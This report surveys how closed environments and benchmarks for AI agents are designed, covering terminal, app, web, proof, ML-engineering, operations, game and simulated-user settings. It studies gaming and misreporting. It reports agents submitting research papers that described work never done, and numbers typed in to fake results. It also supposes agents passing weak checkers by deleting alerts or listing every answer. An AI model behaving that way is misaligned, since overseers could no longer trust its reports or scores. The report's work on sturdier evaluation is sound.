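An evaluator can test the first four before running any model. Testing the fifth requires knowledge of the real work, and an environment can meet the other four and still leave out the hard part. For example, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the organisation's standard for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

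### Command-line work

In a terminal environment, the agent acts by typing text commands, and the state is the files and running programs on one machine. Terminal-Bench is the best-known benchmark of this kind. Each task consists of a written instruction, a container, a set of tests and a reference solution, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026). The benchmark includes a simple scaffold that sends keystrokes to a terminal session, which stays open between turns. In *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 21 of 36 tasks from version 2.0 with this scaffold.

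One task in the first version of Terminal-Bench required the agent to download a YouTube video. Terminal-Bench (2025) reports that YouTube kept changing its bot protection. The harness could reset the container but could not control these changes, so a solution that worked one day might fail the next.

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 87.64% in October 2026, according to Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which leaves little room to tell strong models apart. Version 3.0, from July 2026, replaced the tasks with 74 harder ones, on which the best models initially scored about 34%. The new tasks also separated models more widely. The gap between Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 grew from 4.9 points on version 2.1 to 12.7 on version 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench.

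Version 4.0 followed in August with 66 tasks. *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, lists Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra with 64.1%. These gaps are probably too small to rank the three, since Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, a separate leaderboard for the same tasks, gives most models a margin of about ±3 points.

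Scores from different versions are not comparable. Fable 5 rose from 33.8% on version 3.0 to 44.5% on version 4.0, although the model had not changed. The maintainers had removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and given every task a time limit of eight hours. All the latest models always solved two of the removed tasks, so removing those two would by itself have lowered the score. However, *Benchmarks as Software* found that after an earlier update repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, scores rose by up to 12 points across 19 agents but the ranking stayed almost the same.

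To make such changes manageable, Terminal-Bench now gives each part of the version number a meaning:

| Part that changes | What changed | What other teams must do |
|---|---|---|
| First, as in 3.0 to 4.0 | Tasks, prompts, tools or resources | Run the agents again |
| Second, as in 4.0 to 4.1 | The checkers | Grade the saved work again |
| Third, as in 4.0.0 to 4.0.1 | Documentation and other details | Nothing |

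Version 4.1 keeps the 66 tasks of version 4.0 and updates the checkers. Nobody has to pay for new runs because the harness copies the agent's finished work out of its container, stores it and checks it in a second container. Using a second container also keeps the agent away from the tests.

The design can extend to work that has little to do with programming, because the results are files that a program can examine. Besides code, agents in version 3.0 submit database snapshots, chip designs, Lean proofs, musical scores and engineering drawings. *Terminal-Bench-Science* uses the same design for 70 research tasks written by scientists. In the first results, Terminal-Bench ran each model three times per task, and Claude Opus 5 led with 30.0%. Snorkel AI now lists GPT-6 Astra at 68.1%.

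Terminal-Bench is not strictly closed. Agents in version 3.0 have open internet access because the developers want to see what agents can do with all their tools. The prompt tells agents not to look for solutions, which the developers describe as surprisingly effective. Even so, two of the eight tasks they later removed had public solutions. Websites can also change between runs, which a prompt can't prevent.

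ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, is a stricter example. The agent receives a program it can run but not read, and its user documentation, and has to write new code that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small utilities to the database system SQLite. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* gives the limits as 1,000 steps and six hours, with no internet access. The agents in the original study spent 23% to 34% of their actions experimenting with the program they had to reproduce.

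The original program determines the right output for any input, which solves part of the problem of defining success. A separate agent wrote the tests by exploring the program and its source code. The developers kept a test only if the original program passed it and a dummy program failed it. The tests still cover only the behaviour that the agent explored, so a copy of SQLite could pass them all and corrupt a database in an untested situation.

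*TerminalWorld* (2026) argues that tasks in existing command-line benchmarks often differ from what developers do at a terminal, so a high score may not indicate competence at routine work. Tasks built from real bugs are closer to practice, but their solutions are often public. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives two reasons for abandoning the best-known set of real bugs: solutions had leaked into training data, and some tests were flawed.

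### Databases and everyday apps

Databases fit the design even better, because the whole state is a set of tables. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark, simulates nine everyday apps, including shopping, email and payment apps, and fills them with the records of about 100 fictional people. The agent writes code that calls the apps' 457 functions. After the run, tests check whether the agent made the required changes to the databases and whether it made any others.

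Suppose the agent has to split a grocery bill among three roommates and request each person's share. The checker can look for three new payment requests with the right people and amounts. It should ignore the requests' order and timestamps, because these can vary between correct runs. It can then confirm that nothing else has changed, which would catch an agent that also emptied the shopping basket. Zhu and colleagues recommend that the expected result include every state that a successful agent could produce, which is easy to forget when the checker uses a single stored copy of the "right" database.

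When AppWorld appeared, an agent built on GPT-4o solved about 49% of its normal tasks and 30% of a harder set. Newer benchmarks apply the same idea to business software. EnterpriseOps-Gym covers eight areas of business, and Artificial Analysis grades it on the final state of the databases. In AutomationBench, agents get credit for the objectives they complete without breaking the rules they were given. On SnorkelRevOps, which covers company systems for managing sales and revenue, the best model listed by Snorkel AI passes only 18.4% of tasks.

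Everyday tasks are difficult partly because people's files are messy, and a tidy simulation removes that difficulty. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) therefore bases its 100 tasks on more than 10 million user requests and places each in a workspace with disorganised files and conflicting sources of information. GPT-6 Astra passed 62.5% of its attempts, and GPT-6.1 Sol passed 61.4% at about a sixth of the token cost. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Snorkel AI lists both models at 58.2% and puts the cost of a full pass at $3,300 for Astra and $600 for Sol.

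Ewington-Pitsos also compared five scaffolds across 12 models, and the scaffolds' average scores ranged only from 42.9% to 45.2%. An individual model's scores could still vary more between scaffolds, so a team that plans to use one model should try more than one scaffold.

A simulated app is less realistic when the task depends on other people. A real roommate might dispute the bill, pay part of it or ask for the receipt. The designer can script some of these responses, but each one makes the environment harder to build and adds to the list of acceptable results.

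### Websites and desktops

An agent that uses a website sees its pages and acts by clicking, typing and opening URLs. WebArena (2023) made website tasks repeatable by hosting its own versions of several kinds of site, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a code-sharing site. One of its 812 tasks asks for the best-selling product of 2022, which the agent can find in the shop's administration pages.

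The state behind these pages is still a database, so an evaluator can save and restore it. The original checkers often looked only for certain words in the agent's answer, so an agent asked for the best-selling product could pass by listing every product in the shop. Zhu and colleagues found that faults in this text matching overstated agents' performance by 5.2%. WebArena Verified, a revision by researchers at the software company ServiceNow, keeps the sites but repairs the tasks. It requires answers in a fixed format, and for tasks that change something, it checks the server's records.

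Hosting a site doesn't remove every technical problem. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the sites in WebArena limited how often an agent could send requests, which stopped some agents from finishing. Resetting several servers also takes longer than copying a folder, and a slow or incomplete reset can affect the next run.

The log also needs more detail. A click recorded as 412 pixels from the left and 230 from the top can't be interpreted without the screen at that moment, because the same click could have hit a different button if a menu opened late. The harness should save the screenshot or page content the model received, and ideally the name of the element it clicked.

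Desktop tasks add programs that were never designed for testing, such as word processors and image editors. Current agents find long desktop tasks difficult. The best OSWorld 2.0 result on Snorkel AI's page is 44.33%, which Claude Opus 5 scored at its highest effort setting with up to 500 steps per task. It scored 36.89% at a lower effort setting.

The main compromise is between repeatability and realism. The first OSWorld benchmark used some live sites, and some tasks became unusable when those sites changed. A self-hosted shop avoids this problem, but it has no changing advertisements, cookie notices or checks that the visitor is human unless someone adds them. An evaluator can add such obstacles and choose them with a random seed, so that the agent has to cope with interruptions and another team can reproduce them.

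### Formal proof

In a proof language such as Lean, the state is a list of statements that remain to be proved, together with the facts available for proving them. An action is a proof step, known as a *tactic*. Lean either rejects the step with an error or applies it and returns the new list.

Suppose the agent has to prove that 0 + n = n for every natural number n. This is less obvious to Lean than n + 0 = n, because Lean defines addition by counting up from the first number. The agent can choose *induction*, which replaces the goal with two smaller ones:

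- 0 + 0 = 0
- if 0 + n = n, then 0 + (n + 1) = n + 1

The first goal follows from the definition of addition. For the second, the definition turns 0 + (n + 1) into (0 + n) + 1, and the assumption turns that into n + 1. Once no goals remain, Lean checks the complete proof.

Lean's feedback is much more reliable than a test in *Parallel*, which a program may pass through lucky timing, because a proof step that Lean accepts is always valid. A valid step may still be a bad choice, since it can break a goal into smaller ones that are harder to prove than the original. Runs are also simple to reset and replay because they are entirely text.

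Checking a formal proof usually takes a tiny fraction of the effort of finding it, and the evaluator doesn't need to know a solution in advance. An unsolved conjecture can therefore serve as a task just as well as a textbook exercise. This makes formal proof one of the few domains in which the evaluator can always set harder tasks as agents improve.

The evaluator has to use the same version of Lean's mathematical library for every run. The library already contains the theorem that 0 + n = n, so an agent that may cite it can prove it in one step. A new version could add a theorem that makes a hard task just as trivial. Published problem sets also become less useful as systems improve. By mid-2025, ByteDance's Seed-Prover had solved nearly all of miniF2F, a collection of 488 mostly competition problems that researchers had used since 2021.

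This domain is limited because only a small share of work has been expressed in Lean. Someone must translate the goal into Lean before the agent starts, and a question in law or medicine may have no agreed translation.

### Machine-learning engineering

Here the agent tries to improve a predictive model. The state includes its code, data and trained models, and the actions are edits and experiments. The check runs the final model on test data the agent has never seen. *AGENT4SCI*, the testbed from Zhong and colleagues, contains 25 such tasks from 20 scientific benchmarks. Each run gets eight high-end GPUs for 12 hours.

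One task is to find cones, a type of landform, in images of Mars. Claude Opus 4.6 replaced the published detection program with Faster R-CNN, another existing program. This raised the accuracy score from 16.5 to 30.4 out of 100.

The tasks use different measures, so the researchers convert each score *s* into a relative improvement over the published baseline *b*. When higher scores are better, the formula is

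Δ = (s − b) / |b| × 100%

At least one agent improved on every benchmark. The average improvement was 10.4% for Claude Opus 4.6, 9.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 6.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 4.4% for Codex with GPT-5.4. Newer models have since replaced these. Zhong and colleagues warn against ranking the agents by these averages because long runs vary so much.

The formula is another reason for caution because it makes the same gain look larger when the baseline is low. The 13.9-point gain on the Mars task, for example, counts as an 84% improvement. Opus improved the two Mars tasks by 46.4% on average and a power-grid benchmark by 64.4%. These two results contribute 5.5 of the 10.4 percentage points in Opus's average improvement across 20 benchmarks. An evaluator could also publish the median improvement, which a few large gains would barely affect.

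The score also shows little about how the agent made progress. When the researchers read the logs, they found mostly routine engineering, such as adjusting the learning rate or enlarging the model, and few ideas specific to the scientific problem. Adding instructions for generating ideas, managing experiments and reviewing progress on a schedule raised Opus's average from 10.4% to 20.1%. The scaffold made a much larger difference here than in ShellBench, although ShellBench compared complete scaffolds and this experiment added instructions to one.

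Preparing the tasks took considerable human effort. Zhong and colleagues had to reproduce each task's published result before accepting it. Three benchmarks needed a training procedure that their creators had not released, and two had no separate validation data for choosing between models. The researchers kept ten of one conference's 497 benchmark papers. That figure understates how widely the design applies, because they rejected many papers only because they weren't about science. But it shows that a published score and public code don't make a task ready for agents.

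### Computer operations

When an online service fails, operations staff study alerts and logs, find the cause and fix it. IBM's ITBench tests agents on this work in Kubernetes, software that runs and restarts containers across many machines. In a live version of such a task, the harness starts a small cluster, introduces a fault and lets the agent investigate and make changes.

Suppose a shop's payment page stops working because a new network rule blocks its connection to the database. The alerts point to the payment page. An agent could restart the page or delete the alerts, but only removing the rule would fix the problem. If the checker tested only whether the alerts had disappeared, an agent could pass by deleting them. The checker should therefore send test payments through the repaired system and confirm that the other services still work.

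A live cluster is hard to reset exactly. Dozens of programs start at slightly different times and exchange messages in different orders from run to run, so the same repair may work immediately one time and take several minutes another. The evaluator can restore the configuration and replay the same customer traffic, but some variation will remain.

Artificial Analysis avoids this problem in its own version, *ITBench-AA*, by giving the agent a snapshot of an incident. The agent reads the alerts, events and connections between services, then names the components responsible. This makes the environment fully repeatable and gives the checker a definite answer to check. But the agent can no longer test an explanation by changing something and watching the result, and it doesn't have to repair anything, so a high score is evidence only of skill at diagnosis.

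In IBM's results from early 2025, agents resolved fewer than one in seven of the live incidents, using models that are now out of date. A team that wants to test both skills could use snapshots for most runs and reserve the live cluster for a smaller number of repairs, each repeated several times.

### ARC-AGI-3 and other games

Among games, ARC-AGI-3 is the most similar to ParallelOPM. ARC Prize launched it in March 2026. It consists of small puzzle games on a coloured grid, each with several levels. The agent sees the grid, chooses from a few actions and sees what changes. The game determines when a level is complete, so success needs no separate judge.

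The largest difference from ParallelOPM is that ARC-AGI-3 measures whether a model can discover the rules, not whether it can apply rules it has read. Maram's prompt had more than 280 lines explaining how *Parallel* works, while an agent in ARC-AGI-3 has to discover what its actions do and even what the goal is. In one public game, the player moves around a map and has to alter a key until it matches a door. A person usually works this out by trying a few moves, noticing what changes and testing a guess.

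The second difference is the scoring. ParallelOPM allowed 40 turns and counted any solution within them equally. ARC-AGI-3 compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number that people needed. At launch, the score for a completed level was

score = (human actions / agent actions)², with a maximum of 1

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the human baseline scores 25% on the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An agent that tries every possible move therefore scores almost nothing, even if it eventually completes the level.

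When the games launched, people could solve all of them, while the leading models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% in a harness adapted to OpenAI's models, the first perfect score that ARC Prize had verified. It scored 70.3% in the standard harness; the choice of harness had also affected GPT-6 Astra's score. Only the 70.3% is comparable with other companies' standard-harness scores, but the perfect score shows that the model can learn these games as efficiently as the human baseline when it has the memory features its developer designed for it.

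The formula also makes scores below 100% hard to interpret. If it still applies, 70.3% could mean that Astra completed every level with about 19% more actions than the baseline (1/1.19² ≈ 0.70), or that it matched the baseline on about 70% of the levels and failed the rest. A model that scores under 1% may still have completed some levels. Publishing the share of levels completed next to the efficiency score would distinguish these cases.

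Civilization V, a strategy game that lasts hundreds of turns, only partly meets the conditions. A program can easily tell who won, but one winner among eight players is very little information for such a long run. *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a program to estimate each player's chance of winning from the state of the game at every turn, and uses the estimates to rate the players.

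The game's own score would have been a simpler measure, but it predicted military victories well and other kinds poorly. Over 307 games, none of the seven language models consistently beat the strategy program included in their version of the game. That program had a rating of 1500, and a version with most of its strategy switched off had 1339. On the usual rating scale, the weaker version would finish ahead of the full program about 28% of the time.

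The estimates give far more information per game than the final result, but they are a less certain check. In 146 of 551 games, the researchers had to correct them because the player who looked strongest overall did not win. Evaluators who use this method should keep the actual winner as the main result when they can run enough games, and publish the estimating program so others can apply it to the same logs.

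Word games can be much cheaper. *A Third Paradigm for LLM Evaluation* (Schlangen, Hakimov and colleagues, 2025) describes clembench, a collection in which models play games such as Taboo. One player must describe a word, such as "ugly", without using it or certain related words, and the other tries to guess it. A program passes messages between the players and enforces the rules. The standard set of 14 text games has 817 puzzles, which take a mid-sized open-weight model about six hours on two graphics processors. A simple new game can take as little as two or three hours to program.

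Taboo only partly meets the first condition, because the second player is also a language model. Restoring the game to its starting point doesn't guarantee the same guess after the same clue. When both players are copies of one model, a failure could come from a bad clue or a bad guess, and the evaluator needs the log to tell which. Pairing each tested model with the same fixed partner would make the models easier to compare, though some may understand that partner better than others do.

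### Domains compared

The table rates each domain as evaluators currently test it. Bold type marks the condition that is hardest to meet.

| Domain | Can reset the state | Can record actions | Can write success as a program | Checking is cheap | Keeps what matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concurrency puzzle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Small board, rules explained in full** |
| Command-line work | Yes, if offline | Yes | **Tests miss some errors** | Usually | Partly; routine work may differ |
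| Databases and apps | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it accepts all valid results | Yes | **Other people rarely respond** |
| Websites and desktops | **Only for self-hosted copies, and slowly** | Yes, with screenshots | Often | Yes | Partly; copies lack interruptions |
| Formal proof | Yes | Yes | **Only after someone formalises the goal** | Yes | Yes, for mathematics |
| Machine-learning engineering | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a score | Yes, compared with training | **Routine tuning can earn a high score** |
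| Computer operations | **Snapshots only; live clusters vary** | Yes | Yes, for known faults | Usually | Partly; snapshots leave out repairs |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **Invented games, unlike most work** |

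## Where does the design fit only in part?

Some of the work people most want agents to do doesn't meet one of the five conditions for transfer. An evaluator can't reset a customer to the same state of mind before each run, and no program can list every acceptable research paper. A long strategy game has a definite winner, but the result reveals little about the hundreds of decisions that led to it. When several models play each other, the result also depends on the opponents. Designers usually keep as much of the closed design as they can and replace the rest with a simulation, an estimate or a judgement.

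### Customer service and simulated users

Testing a customer-service agent requires a customer, and recruiting people for every run would be slow and expensive. τ-bench and its successors instead use a second language model as the customer, with private instructions about who the customer is and what they want. This *simulated user* is part of the environment, and its output varies like that of any language model. The conversation may therefore differ from what the designers intended, even if the checker compares the final database exactly.

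In τ²-bench, from June 2025, Sierra tried to control the simulated user more tightly. The customer in its telecom tasks has a simulated phone with 30 commands, such as switching airplane mode on or off. The agent can't operate the phone, so it has to guide the customer through the repair, and the checker tests whether the phone works at the end. Two people then reviewed each conversation in a sample where gpt-4.1 played both the agent and the customer.

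| Domain | Conversations with a user error | Conversations with an error that made success impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 47% | 13% |
| Retail | 40% | 12% |
| Telecom | 16% | 6% |

The phone made the user more reliable, but errors of this kind still limit every agent's score. If they occurred independently in 13% of airline runs, a faultless agent would pass four out of four runs only 57% of the time (0.87⁴). In telecom the figure would be 78%.

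Sierra also ran the telecom tasks without a user by giving the agent control of the phone. Adding the user back lowered the success rate by 18 points for gpt-4.1 and 25 points for o4-mini. Most of the drop is probably due to the difficulty of guiding another person, although the user's mistakes must cause some of it.

Newer models haven't removed the problem. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and changed only the model playing the user. Across seven user models, the average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, and the retail score from 58.8% to 88.6%. Each user model attempted each task only once, but a 30-point gap over 114 retail tasks is far too large to be luck.

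In 24.4% of the successful runs, the user broke its instructions, most often by volunteering information too early. One user opened with its name and phone number, so the agent never had to ask for them. Volunteering information early barely affected success rates, but the agent made about one fewer tool call per successful run. In another successful run, the user said it was turning off airplane mode but never did. Jain and Sandhu used a language model to find such errors, but it missed some. In 54 telecom runs, the user skipped an action it should have taken, and 23 of those runs met every criterion the model checked.

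An agent's success rate can also change when people replace the simulated user. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) asked people in four countries to play the customer in 18 retail tasks from τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. With American participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with a simulated user, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed 60% of the time with a simulated user.

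The first gap is probably exaggerated. The researchers had sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs, and the agent would tend to do better in new runs on tasks chosen because all five had failed. That doesn't explain the second gap, although each difficulty level had only three tasks. The agent also succeeded more often with speakers of Standard American English (50.6%) than with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%), a difference that a test with only one simulated user would not show.

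Some benchmarks are less sensitive to which model plays the user. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reports standard deviations of 2.2 and 1.4 points on its two success measures when different models play the user. *BizAgentBench* (2026) also found a small spread. Its simulated users had broken the rules of the conversation on 4 of 50 tasks, and on none after a new prompt told them what order to act in and when to hand control back to the agent. Strict instructions like these may explain why the results are more stable, but they also make the user less like a person. *τ-Voice* (2026), which tests agents on simulated phone calls, acknowledges that its callers are more patient than real ones and have perfect memory.

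A simulated user that sounds human may still be a poor substitute for real users when testing agents. In *SWE-Together* (2026), people who compared real and simulated users of coding agents mistook the simulated one for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But Kantharuban and Mueller (2026), in *CUEing User Simulators*, found that even when a simulator closely resembles people, agents don't necessarily succeed and fail with it as they do with people.

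In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users, such as approving broken work. Four earlier sets of quality measures detected at most six of the faults. None detected a user that favoured one agent, the fault most likely to corrupt a ranking. The researchers' own measures detected all ten, but the researchers had also designed the faults.

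Evaluators should fix and report the simulated user's model and prompt, as they do for the agent, and measure the simulated user's errors before the main study. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, tested three candidate user models with three agents and chose the one that made the fewest errors. Repeating some runs with a second user model would show whether the agents' ranking depends on the choice of user model. A few conversations with real people would show whether either simulated user behaves enough like a real one.

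### Research and other work with many good answers

Two agents can replicate the same machine-learning paper with completely different code, so there is no single final state to check for. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) instead grades each replication with a rubric in the form of a tree. The first branches might be the paper's main contributions, which divide into experiments and then into single requirements. Each of these is small enough for an expert who knows the paper to check in less than 15 minutes. The rubrics for 20 papers contain 8,316 such requirements.

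A requirement can concern whether the code looks correct, whether it ran, or whether its results match the paper's. Before grading, the harness copies the agent's work to a fresh machine and runs it there, which helps distinguish real results from numbers the agent typed into a file. A judging model then passes or fails each requirement. The score of each branch is the weighted average of the scores *s* below it:

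branch score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose an agent tries to replicate a paper with two contributions. It writes and runs the code for the first but gets the wrong results, which earns 0.5, and it fully replicates the second, which earns 1. If the first contribution has three times the weight of the second, the total is (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.625. With equal weights it is 0.75, so the choice of weights alone changes the score for the same work by 12.5 percentage points.

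Starace and colleagues set the weights by hand. They wrote each rubric with an author of the paper being replicated, which took several weeks per paper. An author is well placed to decide what counts as a replication, but another expert might choose different requirements or weights. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark of software documentation, warns that when one maintainer per project writes the rubric, that person's preferences change what the benchmark measures.

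The small questions also need judgement. PaperBench's judge, based on o3-mini, scored an F1 of 0.83 against human grades, compared with 0.49 for random answers. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) In *Autorubric* (2026), two judging models agreed on 78.5% of verdicts about research reports, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.53. Kappa was highest for the weakest system (0.65) and lowest for the best one (0.40). Rubric scores may therefore be least reliable for comparing the strongest agents, which is often what people want them for.

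Clearer rubric wording can improve agreement. *LH-Bench* (2026) replaced general labels such as "Expert" with criteria that a judge could check in the log, such as whether the agent created one file before another. Kappa rose by 0.15, but the new rubric also had half as many items and came from human experts instead of a language model, so the wording may not explain the whole increase.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extended rubrics to unsolved problems. Ten scientists proposed 15 follow-ups to papers, mostly their own, and stated what each would have to establish to succeed. For a study of a quantum method, for example, the agent might have to find out how much hardware noise the method can tolerate. Nobody knows the right number in advance, but a judge can check whether the agent ran the necessary experiments and whether the numbers in its paper match its logs.

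None of the 135 submissions from nine agents met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, often because they described work the agent had never done. Unlike PaperBench, this benchmark requires a submission to meet every criterion. That prevents good writing from compensating for invented results, but it makes the verdict sensitive to the judge's mistakes. With 50 criteria and a judge that wrongly fails 2% of satisfied ones, a perfect submission would pass only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Lee and colleagues reduce this risk by judging each criterion four times, and also report a version that requires only 90% of the criteria. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the agent that passed the integrity check most often, so the comparison between agents needs confirmation from a different judge.

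### Long games with a single result

CivBench, Chen and colleagues' benchmark of eight-player Civilization V games, rates players by their estimated chance of victory at every turn. It bases the estimates on 23 features of the position, such as technology and number of cities. It then averages each player's estimates over the game, giving later turns more weight, and compares each player with the strongest one.

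The researchers tested the accuracy of the estimates in three ways. First, they predicted the winners of games that were not in the estimator's training data. They measured error with *log loss*, the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability the estimator gave to what actually happened. Giving every player a one-in-eight chance produces a log loss of 0.377. Using the game's own score to make predictions reduced it to 0.291, and using the chosen estimator reduced it to 0.260. As expected, the error shrank as each game went on.

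Second, the researchers examined which features the estimator relied on. Growth, influence and the game's score mattered most, which is plausible. Military features mattered surprisingly little, even in games that ended in conquest. The researchers suggest that the score already reflects military strength and that a snapshot of one turn can't show which way a war is going.

Third, they built seven estimators with different methods and calculated a separate set of player ratings from each. The average correlation between these sets was 0.925, so the ratings depend little on the method. But all seven learned from the same games and six used largely the same features, so they could share a bias.

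The first test is the most convincing, though it shows only that the estimator can recognise a winning position. A player may reach such a position through a lucky start or through the game's built-in program, which carries out the tactical moves for every model. A more direct test would be to calculate the ratings from half of the games and use them to predict the winners of the other half.

Even with the extra information, ratings took time to settle. One version of Qwen 3.5 had a rating of about 1550 after a few strong games but only about 1425 after 50 to 60 games. The ratings also apply only to the mix of opponents in the study.

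### When the score depends on the opponents

*MINDGAMES* (2026) analyses a competition in which 944 agents from 76 teams played four games against one another. Software enforced the rules, decided the winners and logged every turn, so the environment met most of the conditions for a closed design. The ratings were still hard to interpret because they depended on how well the other agents played.

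The problem was worst in Secret Mafia, where six players with hidden roles try to identify or deceive one another. The top agent in the small-model division made an error in 4 of its 130 games, but at least one opponent made an error in 129 of them. An opponent's error ended 61 of the games. Games that ended early typically lasted fewer than three turns, compared with the usual 8 to 12. The agent's rating is mainly evidence that it could follow the rules while others failed to, though it may also have been good at deception.

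Colonel Blotto, in which two players divide troops among battlefields, gave a clearer result. The top three small-model agents caused no errors in 446 games, and their opponents caused only six. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the logs list no errors, partly because the software replaced every invalid move with "cooperate".

*MINDGAMES* suggests a warning rule that other competitions could use. If more than about 30% of games contain an error, and games that break off typically end before half their expected length, the ranking reflects agents' ability to stay in the game more than their strategy.

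The organisers also released a frozen set of opponents, chosen from strong agents that rarely made errors. A new agent plays them on a fixed schedule that balances the roles, because the mafia side wins more often. The opponents' ratings never change, so two agents tested a year apart face the same opponents with the same ratings.

This restores much of the repeatability of a closed environment, but the opponents are language models and may play differently each time. They also come from the division for models with under nine billion parameters, so a strong new model might beat them all. Developers could also train an agent to exploit patterns in the opponents' play. One team in the competition found that its agents had become too specialised against particular troop allocations. Keeping a second set of opponents secret would help detect this.

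### Combining exact checks, judges and audits

Many tasks have some parts that a program can check and others that need judgement. The main design choice is how to combine the two kinds of result.

*Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) passes or fails each run by an exact check of the final answer and uses judges only to diagnose what happened. Passing runs averaged 72.2% on the judges' rubrics and failing runs averaged 45.8%, so rubric scores alone would have given nearly half marks to analyses with the wrong answer.

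AgentLens, by Podivilov and colleagues at a company that makes a coding agent, instead averages one score from formal checks with five from judging models. The judges rate the final result, obedience to instructions, avoidance of common mistakes, use of tools and pleasantness. Because all six scores have equal weight, an agent that failed every formal check could still get 83 out of 100. Across 15 systems, the judges' five scores correlated with each other at 0.68 to 0.96, so they provide much less than five separate pieces of evidence. They correlated less with the formal score, at 0.40 to 0.69. The formal checks therefore add information that the average partly hides, and publishing the formal score separately would be more useful.

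People can then audit a random sample of the judges' verdicts. *SA-Bench* (2026), another benchmark of paper replication, did this for 200 claims and found that the judge's verdicts matched the human assessment about 87% of the time. Most disagreements were over whether a mechanism was incomplete or missing.

An audit can also correct the score. The evaluator adds the average difference between people and the judge in the sample to the judge's score on the full set:

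corrected score = judge on all items + (people on sample − judge on sample)

Suppose an automatic judge passes 70% of 2,000 items. In a random sample of 200 of them, it passes 72% and people pass 64%. Subtracting this 8-point difference from 70% gives a corrected score of 62%. If the judge and the people disagree on 13% of the sample, the margin of error is about ±5 points, compared with about ±7 for the human verdicts alone. The correction matters because automatic judges can be consistently lenient. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), the automatic judge was on average 6.4 points more lenient than the human graders.

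The people in the audit also need to agree with one another. Podivilov and colleagues report that their judge agreed with human annotators at least as well as the annotators agreed among themselves, but they describe this as an impression from small, informal experiments. Even if a careful study found the same result, the reason could be that the rubric was too vague for anyone to apply consistently.

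### Do exact checks favour what is easy to check?

Evaluators who insist on exact checks may neglect important work that is hard to verify, and developers may then improve their agents mainly on what the tests cover. Podivilov and colleagues give documentation as an example. A program can confirm that a file exists, but users care whether the documentation is accurate and readable. About half of the problems in *Into the Unknown* are exploratory and have no single number to optimise, so a benchmark limited to exact checks would probably leave them out.

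Defenders of exact checks can reply that a vague criterion hides disagreement about what good work is. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) tested this with language models as evaluators. When each model wrote its own rubric, the average correlation between their scores was about 0.24. It rose to about 0.62 when they shared just the names of the qualities to assess. Much of the agreement between judges may therefore come from scoring the same list of qualities. This supports the reply, but it also means that two judges can agree because they share a rubric that leaves out something important.

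Exact checks don't avoid the problem, because someone has to decide what to check. Half of τ-bench's airline tasks have faults, which shows how easily those decisions go wrong. But anyone can rerun an exact check and point to the mistaken line, which is much harder with an overall impression of quality.

The objection is most useful for choosing tasks, and the reply for grading them. An evaluator can start by choosing tasks that matter, then use programs for whatever they can check exactly and write down the remaining criteria in enough detail for people to dispute them. In *DoGBench*, maintainers who saw an automatically generated rubric after writing their own often accepted criteria they had not thought to include.

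## Does success inside predict success outside?

Agents that score well in one closed environment tend to score well in others, at least when the agents differ widely in ability. The correlation is weaker among agents of similar ability, and a high score can overstate how useful an agent will be in real work. People draw three different conclusions from a score, and each needs its own evidence.

| Conclusion | Evidence needed |
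|---|---|
| The agent can solve other puzzles of the same kind | Results on many new puzzles with different layouts and sizes |
| The agent will do well in another domain | Scores in both domains for the same agents, with enough agents to measure how closely the scores are related |
| The agent is useful in real work | Judgements from people who would accept or reject the work, or a measured effect on their work |

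### The dining philosophers

Changing the conditions can overturn a conclusion about a model even when the puzzle stays the same. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested language models on the dining philosophers problem, a concurrency puzzle from 1965. Philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on the same side, each holds one fork and waits for the other, which is a deadlock.

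Copies of one model play all the philosophers. At each step, a philosopher can take the left fork, take the right fork, release its forks or wait. It sees only its own forks and whether the adjacent ones are free. When five philosophers moved at the same time and could not communicate, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of games and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%. Players that moved at random deadlocked in only 13.3%.

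Judging from the logs, a model may do worse than chance because its copies reason alike. In one game, three copies of GPT-5.2 each took the right fork first to follow a "consistent order". If N philosophers each picked a side at random, the chance that all would pick the same side on the first step would be 2/2ᴺ, which is 25% for three philosophers, 6% for five and 0.2% for ten. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 95% of games with three philosophers.

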